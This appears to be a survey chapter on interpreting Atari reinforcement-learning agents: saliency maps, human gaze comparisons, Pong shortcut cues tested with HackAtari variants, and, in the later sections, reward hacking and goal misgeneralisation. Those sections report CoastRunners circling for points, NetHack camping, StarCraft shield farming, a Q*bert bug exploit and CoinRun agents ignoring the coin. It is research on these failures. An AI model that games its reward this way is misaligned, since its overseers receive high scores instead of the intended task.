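Suppose three actions have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.5, 1.2 and 0.1. The differences are 0.5, −0.2 and −0.1, and their squares add up to 0.30. The saliency is half that sum, 0.15. Replacing the logits with the network's estimate of the state value gives a second map, which shows what affects the agent's forecast of its score. The frames were 80 pixels square and the researchers tested every fifth pixel in each direction, so a map takes 256 extra runs of the network. They chose blurring over covering the area with a grey square because a square adds edges and a colour that the network may respond to.

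The formula makes saliency maps easy to misread. If blurring a patch raises all three logits by 1, the saliency is 1.5, ten times as high as in the example, even though the action probabilities don't change. Blurring the middle of a large empty area changes nothing, so a gap in traffic can be dark on the map even when it is the reason an agent crosses the road. Saliency also measures how much something influences a choice, not how much the choice matters. When a paddle has 30 steps to spare, something on the screen may still determine which way it drifts, and will light up on the map even though the drift is worth no points.

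Gradient methods skip the blurring and calculate the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ of an output $f$ with respect to each pixel $x_i$. They are much faster because one backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels. But a derivative measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, and the combination of tiny changes that moves the output most may look like static rather than something that could happen in the game. Greydanus and colleagues found gradient maps of Atari agents hard to read for this reason. Grad-CAM is a compromise. It uses gradients only back to the network's last convolutional layer, weights that layer's feature maps by them, and adds the maps into a coarse map of regions.

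Greydanus and colleagues tested their method on agents whose cue they already knew. They added a row of pixels to the top of each frame that revealed the move an expert agent would make, and trained networks to predict that move. Control networks got random pixels in the same place. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of network apart by watching them play, but in all three games the maps highlighted the added pixels only for the networks that could use them as hints. So the method can find a cue when the cue is a distinct patch that the network depends on heavily. Most claims about real agents concern something less distinct, such as aiming or avoiding danger.

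### Agents' maps and human gaze

A saliency map alone doesn't show what a good player should respond to. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) provides a human reference, with eye movements recorded from four amateur players over 117 hours and 20 Atari games. The dataset contains about 8 million actions and 328 million gaze samples, with an average gaze error of 0.4 degrees of visual angle. The game waited at every frame until the player pressed a key, which raised scores and gave players time to look at everything they needed to.

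In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used these recordings to study 540 PPO agents on six games. Agents reach situations that good players never do, so many of their frames have no matching human gaze data. The researchers therefore trained a network to predict where a person would look, and compared its predictions with blur-based saliency maps on 100 frames per game.

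The average correlation between the two maps was 0.17 before any training and 0.32 after. More than half of the final resemblance was there from the start, probably because untrained networks already respond to edges and contrast, which also attract the eye. The gaze model's own correlation with real gaze was only 0.56, so the highest correlation one could expect is well below 1, and 0.32 is a moderate likeness by comparison.

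Correlation penalises an agent for responding to places where people don't look. Guo and colleagues also used a measure aimed at the opposite error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_i Q_i \log \frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

$Q$ is the gaze map and $P$ is the agent's map, each scaled to add up to 1. Pixels that nobody looks at have $Q_i = 0$ and add nothing to the score, while a pixel that people look at but the agent barely responds to adds a lot. Responding to pixels that nobody looks at still raises the score indirectly, because it leaves less of $P$ for the places people look. If half of an agent's map matches human gaze perfectly and the other half falls where nobody looks, the agent scores $\log 2$, or 0.69, instead of 0.

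Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, used the same measure to check whether the likeness is specific to each game. They compared the gaze maps for each game with the saliency maps of agents trained on that game and on the five others. For Asterix, the divergence was 1.72 with the Asterix agent and between 3.13 and 14.61 with the rest. The matching agent had the lowest divergence in all six games, though only narrowly in Phoenix, where its divergence was 3.55 and the Ms. Pac-Man agent's was 3.59.

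Guo and colleagues found that as agents trained, their scores and their similarity to human gaze rose together, with an average correlation of 0.81. Two things that both improve with practice will correlate whether or not one helps the other, so this alone is weak evidence that looking where people look makes an agent better. Comparing different learning algorithms avoids part of that problem, and the correlation across them was 0.63 over five games.

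The discount factor also changed what agents responded to. In Breakout, agents trained with $\gamma = 0.9$ responded mainly to the ball, those trained with the usual 0.99 to both the ball and the counter showing the remaining lives, and those trained with 0.9999 to the counter. This is unsurprising, because a reward 50 steps away keeps 0.5% of its value at 0.9, 61% at 0.99 and 99.5% at 0.9999. The number of lives left therefore barely affects the return at 0.9 and affects it a great deal at 0.9999.

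In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, agents with the two higher discount factors responded to the oxygen bar while an enemy approached from the left. The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 responded to the enemy, as people do, and scored 15% more than the default agent. Overall, agents with a discount factor of 0.9 matched human gaze most closely. People can glance at the oxygen bar and remember it, whereas an agent that receives only the latest few frames has to read the bar again at every step, so this match doesn't mean that people are short-sighted players.

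In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019) applied Grad-CAM to a Seaquest agent that had never learned to surface for air. Their map showed no strong response to the oxygen bar as the agent suffocated. They suggest that the agent had never connected the bar with the end of the game. This fits its behaviour, but the lack of a strong response on a map is weak evidence by itself.

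Guo and colleagues then looked at the frames just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' maps were less like human gaze than usual, and in one example the agent's map did not highlight an enemy that the gaze model marked. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human gaze than usual. The researchers interpreted the first pattern as a failure to detect the relevant object and the second as a bad decision based on the right information. The second interpretation is less secure because the threat is right beside the player's character just before a collision, so any two maps that both cover the character will be more similar.

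### Attention without eye movement

People can respond to things they aren't looking at, which psychologists call covert attention. An eye tracker misses this because it records only where the eye points. If a person looks at something, it probably matters to them, but things they don't look at may matter too. An agent has no equivalent of gaze, since every pixel enters its network at every step. Researchers use the word "attention" for both people and agents, but for people they measure gaze direction, while for agents they measure how sensitive the network's output is to changes on the screen.

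Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, estimated how much players rely on parts of the screen they aren't looking directly at. They trained networks to predict the actions of the Atari-HEAD players in all 20 games, withholding different information from different networks, and compared the networks with a baseline that always guesses the player's most common action. Blanking out the screen beyond about 6 degrees from the point of gaze removed 35 to 44% of the networks' advantage over this baseline. Withholding the gaze data but keeping the full screen removed only 2 to 3%.

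Players' decisions therefore seem to depend heavily on parts of the screen they aren't looking at. However, a player may be remembering an object they looked at two seconds earlier, which the networks would find in the periphery. A region can also help predict an action without the player having used it. The periphery's importance varied a lot between situations. In about a third of them, the area around the gaze was nearly enough to predict the action. In just under a quarter, removing the periphery lowered the average probability that the networks gave to the player's real action from about 85% to below 40%.

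A second approach is to look for the parts of the screen that predict a player's actions, without using eye tracking. In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) trained one network to hide as much of the picture as possible and another to predict the action from what was left. They did this for both people and score-trained agents on six Atari games. Because the same method produced both sets of maps, comparing them is fairer than comparing human gaze with agent saliency.

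Hiding most of the picture reduced accuracy about twice as much for agents' actions as for people's, which suggests that agents' choices depend on information spread more widely over the screen. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the human maps covered the chicken while it waited and the road ahead while it crossed. The agent's map covered most of the cars all the time.

The differences were less clear when Krauss and Yairi compared both sets of maps with predicted gaze. On a scale where 1 is chance, human maps scored 3.75 and agents' maps 3.25, but six games are too few to establish that difference ($p = 0.065$). In Space Invaders, the agent's map was closer to predicted gaze than the human map. A map that marked only the middle of the screen scored 2.92, so a good part of any similarity between a map and human gaze comes from both tending towards the centre.

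Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Eyes*, trained an agent that saw one of 25 patches of the screen at a time, remembered the last four, and chose where to look next as well as what to do. Its reward was the game score minus penalties for pausing and for large eye movements. Added up over the early part of a game, the places it looked resembled the places people look, but it looked at them in a quite different order. In one stretch of Asterix, the agent kept looking at an empty area on the right while the character was in the top left corner. The agent scored about as well as non-expert people in two of the three games, so an agent can match people's scores and look at similar places overall without gathering information as they do.

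### When the stories behind the maps fail

By 2019, researchers were using saliency maps to explain agents much more often than testing the explanations. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims from 11 papers that were based on such maps. Forty explained the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

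Atrey and colleagues turned three typical claims into predictions. They trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, using versions of the games in which an experimenter can move objects and the game redraws the screen correctly.

The claim about Breakout was that agents learn to aim at tunnels, which are holes through the wall of bricks. A player who sends the ball through a tunnel can score quickly as it bounces around behind the wall. Saliency maps often have a bright spot at the tunnel. If the agent responds to tunnels wherever they are, the bright spot should move with the tunnel. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways and also mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. The bright spot didn't reliably follow the tunnel. It faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right, so the original response depended on where the tunnel was.

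Amidar is a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. One explanation was that the agent used the score to guide its route. Amidar plays out the same way each time, so the score could serve as a clock. The researchers froze the display, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps or filled it with random numbers. All four changes affected the reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. The saliency map correctly showed that the display mattered, but the score's brightness hardly changed whether the agent coped or failed, so the map couldn't show what the agent used the numbers for.

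The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, because those seemed to light up more. On blur-based maps from ordinary play, distance and saliency were weakly correlated, at −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved enemies nearer or further away, the correlations shrank to between −0.13 and 0.13. Something else, perhaps the part of the maze or the stage of the game, had probably made enemies both closer and brighter.

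These experiments used only one agent per game, so they can't show how often such claims fail. The Breakout test tracked the bright spot on the map, not the ball. An agent might still send the ball through the moved tunnel, and only a record of its shots could rule that out. The test therefore showed only that the explanation didn't follow from the map.

That step is weak because a map shows only locations, while an explanation must also cover what the network does with the information there. The same pixels can be a score, a clock and a sign of which level the agent has reached. Blurring them damages all three kinds of information at once, so it can't show which one the agent uses. It also produces images that could never appear in the game. People then choose an explanation based on their own expectations. Dubey's experiments showed that people see objects as having purposes, so when a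 gap in the bricks is bright on the map, they think the agent is aiming for it.

Atrey and colleagues still recommended using saliency maps to find hypotheses. Each hypothesis should state which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to recognise, and what this makes it do. Stated this way, the claim about tunnels implies that the agent will steer the ball towards a tunnel wherever one appears, which an experimenter can check.

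A map for the Ms. Pac-Man agents showed no response to the ghosts, which led Greydanus and colleagues to examine the reward. They found that it included no penalty for being caught. This finding doesn't depend on the map, which only helped them decide where to look.

### Testing maps against behaviour

Later work includes the missing experiments. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to each object, reducing each map to a few numbers, such as the shares for the ball, the paddle and the bricks. They measure these numbers on a fixed set of frames throughout training, repeat the main results with other saliency methods, and then change the game to see whether the agent's behaviour depends on the objects with the largest shares.

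Researchers added a second ball to Pong that never affected the score. Trained agents responded to it, though less than to the real ball. In 100 trials where an agent could reach either ball but not both, agents mostly went for the real ball but sometimes chased the other. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preferences. In a version that rewarded the agent for bouncing the second ball off its paddle, agents' saliency and choices both shifted to that ball.

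In Breakout, four learning algorithms produced different profiles. Bricks made up about 60% of the total for two value-based methods, DQN and QR-DQN, but about 20% for two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C. QR-DQN scored about as well as the policy-gradient agents, at around 400 points, so the score alone did not reveal the difference. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while PPO and A2C agents played as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

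This is much stronger evidence than a map alone, because the profile correctly predicted which agents would fail, across ten agents per algorithm. It doesn't show what the value-based agents were using the bricks for. They may have used the pattern of remaining bricks to predict how many points were left to win, which a network trained to estimate action values has to get right. A person would barely notice the new colour, since a recoloured brick is still obviously a brick.

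## Right actions for the wrong reasons in Atari games

An agent can move to the right place by following the wrong object, and if the two objects always move together, its score won't reveal the mistake. This happens in Atari Pong. The agent controls the right paddle, and the game's built-in opponent controls the left. When one side misses the ball, the other scores a point. The first side to reach 21 wins, so the final margin lies between −21 and +21.

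In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered a Pong agent's mistake by reading its decisions as a tree of tests on the positions of objects. The tree chose a move by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, and that the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's is above 0.99. Because the ball also flickers on the screen, the opponent's paddle may well be the more reliable cue.

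### Why copying the opponent works

Suppose the ball's height and the opponent's have the same average, the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The gap between them then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_{\text{gap}} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If the paddle is 16 pixels tall, an agent that centres it on the opponent's height reaches the ball whenever the gap between that height and the ball's is under 8 pixels. If the gaps are normally distributed and $\sigma$ = 40 pixels, the agent reaches about 84% of balls at a correlation of 0.99 and 99.8% at 0.998. It can do better by allowing for the delay, because its last four screens show which way the opponent is moving.

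A policy that follows the opponent picks the same action as one that follows the ball on nearly every frame, and earns nearly the same score. Training on score therefore does little to favour the policy that follows the ball.

Saliency maps don't expose the problem, because they would highlight the opponent's paddle whether an agent was aiming away from the opponent or copying it. For PPO and DQN agents trained on Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seem to be what a good player should watch. By contrast, Greydanus and colleagues had earlier found a strong Pong agent that responded to very little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. They suggested that the agent was exploiting the fact that their version of the game always played out the same way.

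Changing how the opponent moves shows whether an agent is tracking the ball or copying the opponent's paddle. Suppose the opponent hits the ball at a height of 40 pixels and the ball reaches the agent's side at 120. Normally the opponent's paddle also drifts up to about 120, so an agent that copies it is in the right place. If the opponent's paddle instead freezes at 40 while the ball approaches the agent, the copying agent waits at 40 and misses by 80 pixels. A player who watches the ball can still return it, and may even win more easily because the opponent's paddle has farther to move for the next shot.

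Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, ran this test on PPO agents that beat the normal opponent 21–0. Against the opponent that freezes, their average margin fell to −4.4. They still won many points, since a margin of −4 corresponds to losing 17–21. They may have used the ball part of the time, or some balls may have arrived near the height they left from.

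Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues also made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, and their agents dropped to the level of random play. This is weaker evidence than the freezing test, because a screen with a missing paddle looks unlike anything in training. The freezing test keeps every object on the screen and changes only how two of them move in relation to each other. The researchers then trained agents without the opponent among their inputs. These agents could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent, which shows that Pong doesn't require watching the opponent. They relied mostly on steep shots that the opponent struggles to catch.

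### Why researchers test on easier games

If researchers speed up the ball and an agent's score halves, the agent may have depended on the old speed, or the game may just be harder. A person's score would probably fall too. Making the game easier avoids this ambiguity. Any player who follows the ball should do at least as well against an opponent that freezes, so an agent that scores lower must have relied on something the change removed.

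The argument depends on the variant being no harder than the original game. Researchers can check this by asking people to play both versions or by training new agents on the variant from the start. Blüml and colleagues report that earlier work trained new agents on each Pong variant, and that these agents did as well there as ordinary agents do in the ordinary game. The network can therefore learn to beat an opponent that freezes, but training on the ordinary game didn't require it to, because the opponent never froze.

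Earlier tests mostly did not control for difficulty. Many Atari games came with alternative modes and difficulty levels. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), Farebrother, Machado and Bowling trained DQN agents in one mode, tested them in others and found that the agents had overfitted to the version they trained on. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, helped somewhat. But the alternative modes were meant to give players new challenges, so a lower score in another mode could partly reflect a harder game.

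Even a failure on an easier game shows only that the agent depended on something that changed, not what that was. In the road-crossing game Freeway, one variant stops all the cars. A person would walk across, but an agent may have learned to step forward just after a car has passed, so it waits for a car that never comes. That rule suits the traffic in the ordinary game, where it could earn almost as much as a more general rule, but it gives no useful action in a situation that training never included. The evidence for a specific shortcut is much stronger in Pong than in Freeway, because researchers also have the readable decision tree and the agents trained without the opponent.

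### HackAtari and its human players

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced a tool for making such variants and included 50 of them for 16 games. The console's 128 bytes of working memory hold values such as the height of a paddle or the position of a car, and HackAtari overwrites some of these values as the game runs. For example, it can freeze the opponent in Pong by repeatedly writing the old height of the opponent's paddle back into memory while the ball travels towards the agent. The game then draws the screen as usual.

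A year later, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, expanded the collection to more than 200 variants and tested agents trained with several algorithms, including DQN and PPO. The agents had trained only on the original games, and their weights stayed fixed during the test. The researchers also recruited people to play both the original and an altered version of 15 games. Of the 160 who finished, 128 remained after exclusions, although the main text gives the number as 134.

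The agents' scores fell sharply on many of the easier games. One algorithm, IMPALA, trains a single network on the experience of many copies playing in parallel. Its agents lost more than half of their score on 10 of the 15 games. People's scores did not generally fall, though they did on Ms. Pac-Man.

If people also do worse on a variant, it may not be easier in practice, even if its designers meant it to be, so an agent's lower score there is weak evidence that the agent relies on a shortcut.

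The study's title also suggests a wider gap in playing strength than its results support. On the altered games, IMPALA's average human-normalised score was still above 100%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a chosen human baseline. A few very high scores can produce such an average. For example, an agent that scores 1,000% on one game and 50% on nine others averages 145%. In Pong, though, IMPALA outscored people even though it adapted worse to the change. Against the opponent that freezes, people went from losing by 15 points to losing by 12, while IMPALA went from winning by 9 to winning by 6.

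IMPALA's three-point fall is also much smaller than the 25-point fall of the PPO agents that Blüml and colleagues tested. Agents apparently learn the Pong shortcut to very different degrees, so a result for one agent may not apply to another.

### When the easier game removes the points

Making Kangaroo easier can also lower an agent's score, but for a different reason. According to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. But Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found that punching monkeys earns more in total than climbing does, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. They reach fairly high scores without finishing the level. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their agents finished it.

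HackAtari can stop the monkeys from appearing. This makes the game safer for a person trying to reach the joey, but it removes the main source of points for an agent that has learned to punch monkeys. The agent's score could collapse even if it read every object on the screen correctly, because reaching the joey was never its goal. A lower score on this variant would show that the agent's goal differs from a person's, whereas the drop in Pong showed that the agent relied on the wrong cue.

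### Giving agents objects instead of pixels

Giving agents a cleaner input might stop them from picking up shortcuts from raw pixels. Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents on several simplified versions of the screen. Some kept the pixels of the moving objects and blacked out everything else. Others replaced each object with a plain white box, coloured the boxes by type, or put each type of object on a separate layer. A final version replaced the picture with a list of the objects' coordinates and other properties. All the agents beat the normal Pong opponent 21–0.

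| What the agent receives | Margin when the opponent freezes | Margin when the opponent is invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Grey pixels | −4.4 | not given |
| Objects on a black background | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| White boxes | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Boxes coloured by type | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| One layer per type of object | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of coordinates | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The agents that received the most explicit information about objects did worst. Their list of coordinates includes the exact heights of both the ball and the opponent, but doesn't mark the ball as more relevant. Blüml and colleagues think pictures work better because convolutional networks favour things that are close together, and the ball, unlike the opponent, touches the agent's paddle.

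This can't be the whole explanation. The agents that received grey pixels also had a convolutional network, and Pong's background is nearly empty, so blacking it out removes little. Each average also covers only three training runs with ten games each, and some ranges are wide, such as the margin of −2 to 20 for white boxes against the freezing opponent. The table is good evidence that the form of the input affects which cue an agent learns, but weaker evidence about which form is best.

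Changes of colour are easier to deal with. Beylier and colleagues found that value-based agents lost nearly all of their score in Breakout when the bricks were recoloured. An agent that sees objects as white boxes is unaffected, because its input is the same before and after the change. Across the games that Blüml and colleagues tested, agents with simplified pictures generally kept their scores when colours changed. But the object positions came from a tool that reads the game's memory, so the new colours couldn't affect detection. A detector that has to find objects in the picture might fail when the colours change.

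Simplified pictures helped much less when the game's rules changed. In Freeway, changing how the cars behave caused large drops in performance with every kind of input, because a white box's position doesn't show how the box will move next.

Removing information from the picture can also make an agent depend on something new. In Riverraid, the player flies a plane along a winding river and crashes on touching the banks. The simplified pictures left out the river, yet agents trained on them scored around 8,000, slightly more than agents trained on grey pixels, which could see it. They had apparently learned the river's course by playing. Straightening the river makes the game easier only for a player who can see it. When the researchers did this, agents with grey pixels lost 15% of their score and agents with simplified pictures lost 63 to 67%.

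Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026), in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, later found that adding layers of object positions to the raw pixels also made agents more robust than pixels alone. This seems safer than replacing the pixels, because an agent that still receives the picture doesn't have to memorise what a designer left out.

### How fair the comparison with people is

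The people in the HackAtari study had 15 minutes on the altered game and could learn as they played, but the agents couldn't because their weights were fixed. The human scores therefore reflect both what players understood at once and what they learned while playing. Comparing only the first minute of play would separate the two better.

But 15 minutes of ordinary training would probably not have fixed the agents' problems. At 60 frames a second, that is 54,000 frames. The PPO agents of Blüml and colleagues trained on 40 million frames, or about 185 hours of play, and updated their networks every 5,120 frames, so another 15 minutes would have allowed about ten updates. The objection is a good reason not to attribute the human results entirely to understanding the game at first sight, but giving the agents the same practice would most likely show that they also learn slowly.

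A deeper objection is that training never rewarded the agents for generalising. The people already had years of experience with balls, roads and other games, while each agent had trained on one version of one game. If the opponent's paddle always follows the ball, an agent loses no points by copying the paddle. The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. It shows that training on the score of one unchanging game often produces policies that depend on that game's accidental regularities, but not that score-only training must do so when the games vary.

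The size of a fall is also hard to compare between games, since the variants have no common scale of difficulty. Removing enemies that are worth points lowers the highest possible score, so even a perfect player would appear to get worse. A fairer scale would compare the original agent with a new one trained on the variant:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{S_{\text{original agent}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{retrained agent}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

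In the Pong variant where the opponent freezes, random play loses nearly every point and a retrained agent can reach about 21. The PPO agents score −4.4 in this variant, roughly 40% of the way from random play to the retrained agent's score.

### Training on the variants

Retraining an agent for every variant takes a lot of computing, which is one reason to make the games faster. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor. An agent that takes pixels as input can play 100 million steps in under an hour. Because the rules are written as program code, researchers can also change things that HackAtari couldn't change, such as the position of the ladders in Kangaroo, which the original game doesn't keep in its working memory.

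PPO agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games again scored lower on most of the altered versions, including easier ones and ones that only swapped the pictures of objects. Their scores rarely improved. This makes it less likely that the earlier results came from a few unlucky choices of variant, though much the same research group designed both sets. The researchers warn that some changes alter the goal or the best way to play, and they recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules and rewards separately.

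These agents, too, had trained only on the unaltered games. Delfosse and colleagues suggest randomising the rules and pictures during training, much as CoinRun, a platform game built for research, gives agents many generated levels. In Pong, if the opponent froze in one game out of five, an agent that copied its paddle would lose points in those games, and training would favour following the ball. But the variation has to include games where the opponent doesn't follow the ball. If the opponents varied only in colour and all still followed the ball, the agent would have no more reason to watch the ball than before.

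## What goal a trained policy pursues

The Kangaroo agents that punch monkeys instead of rescuing the joey are doing what their training rewarded, even though players understand the game to be about something else. Another agent may behave just as oddly because it learned a goal that coincided with the score during training and no longer does. The score distinguishes the two cases, because the odd behaviour earns points in the first and loses them in the second. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction, and use "goal misgeneralisation" for skilled behaviour that serves the wrong goal in a new situation and therefore scores badly.

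### When the score rewards something else

OpenAI included CoastRunners in an internal set of racing games, assuming that the game's score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could drive in a large circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It didn't finish the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

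A hypothetical example shows why circling can yield a higher return than following the course. Suppose each target is worth 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99. A boat that hits a target now and another every 20 steps has a return of $1/(1-0.99^{20})$, about 5.5. A boat that follows the course and hits one every 40 steps has a return of at most 3.0. Even a 100-point prize at a finish line 1,000 steps away would add less than 0.01 to that return.

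The 20% figure shows that the score is a poor measure of racing. It doesn't show that people are worse at collecting targets, since they were presumably trying to win a race.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for intermediate steps that is supposed to make the final goal easier to learn. Such a reward can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. A potential-based reward gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, such as progress along the track, and pays the agent for the change:

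$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential is zero when the game ends, the discounted sum of these shaping rewards over a whole game is $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This total is the same for every route, so an agent earns nothing extra by circling. CoastRunners, by contrast, awards points for every hit and never takes them back.

In NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, the player must fetch an amulet from deep in the dungeon and carry it back up to ascend. A 2021 contest ranked programs by how many times they ascended, then by median score. None came close to ascending, so median score decided the ranking. Dharna and colleagues write that many of the high-scoring agents learned to "camp" on the early levels and kill monsters there.

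*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the contest's report, suggests that people made part of the choice to camp near the surface. The contest gave each program a range of characters, including weak ones such as the Tourist, and some teams deliberately kept their agents near the surface to protect them. The top three programs were hand-coded, without neural networks. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winner, AutoAscend, stays on the first level until its character reaches experience level 8, then descends quickly. NetHack is therefore good evidence that the score rewards camping, but weaker evidence that learning agents discover this strategy unaided.

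The winning program's median score was 5,300, while human games that end in ascension average 6.98 million. A high enough score usually does mean progress towards winning, but the programs never got near that range. At their level, staying alive near the surface earned more points than trying to progress, although agents that don't explore can run out of food, and many starved. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) therefore reports a second measure alongside the score, which uses records of human games to estimate the chance that a player who has got that far will ascend.

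The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark based on small battles in StarCraft II, had a similar flaw. A separate agent controls each unit in an army, and the agents earned reward for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Units of one race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped design the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents let enemy units "recover their shields, then inflict damage again, in a cycle". If an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, killing it straight away earns 150. Draining the shield and letting it recover earns 50 each time, so after four rounds the agents have earned 200 and can still kill the enemy later.

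### When the software has a bug

CoastRunners, NetHack and the StarCraft shields all work as their programmers intended, and the fix is to change what earns reward. In other cases the reward is reasonable, but a software bug lets the agent collect it without doing the task.

Jakob Foerster, another researcher on the StarCraft benchmark, gave Dharna and colleagues an example. In early experiments without intermediate rewards, results improved steadily, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the team watched the games, they saw the units run out of the area where the agents controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle competently. The team fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary.

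The best-known bug of this kind is in Q*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play it with an evolution strategy, a method that needs no action values or discount factor. Each round makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, has each copy play, and averages the best 50 into the next network, weighting higher scorers more. The total score is the only training signal. One resulting network completes the first level and then hops around with no obvious purpose. The game does not advance to the next level, the platforms blink, and the score climbs towards a million.

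That network averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The networks from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. In 22 of the 30 games the best network failed to trigger the bug and scored low, so the other eight account for nearly all of its average. The test games differed only in the number of idle actions, up to 30, before the network took over. The network had apparently learned movements that trigger the bug only from some starting points.

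Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the line between a bad scoring rule and a bug is fuzzy. For example, instead of changing the boundary, the StarCraft team could have penalised agents for leaving the area. In either case, the policy does well on the measure it was trained on, so the score is enough to explain what it does.

### A coin that moves

The score in CoinRun matches what players think the game is about. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced this platform game, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin gives a reward. The game generates so many levels that an agent can't succeed by memorising a few.

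Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged obstacles well, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward, so nothing in the score favored learning one over the other.

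*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) gives exact rates for a similar agent. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but this is weak evidence that it was aiming for the coin. A program that only moved or jumped right, at random, got it in 55.50%, because coins often lie in the character's path. The trained agent's small lead may come only from surviving longer. In one level it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind the agent. The researchers' proprietary method raised the rate to 71.70%, after a person specified which of two possible goals was correct.

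As a stricter comparison, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin seems to have slightly influenced their actions, even though it clearly wasn't their main target.

When 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over only the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. These results support the explanation that the agents ran past the coin because it had always been at the end of the level in training.

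"Go right" is only one possible description of what the agents learned. To test whether they were instead heading for the wall at the end of every level, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it continued through, so the wall wasn't its destination.

PPO also trains a critic, a second output of the network that estimates the state value, and the critic had learned something different from the policy. Its estimate peaked just before the wall and fell once the agent had passed through. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on the estimate. The policy moved the agent away from the states that the critic rated highest. Inferring a PPO agent's goal from its value estimates may therefore give the wrong answer, because the critic helps to train the policy but doesn't choose the actions.

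Agents in other games also learned substitutes for the intended goal. An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze was later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice was wrong, since training never showed whether colour or shape mattered. In another maze game, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although the extra ones were useless.

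### What a CoinRun network's value estimate depends on

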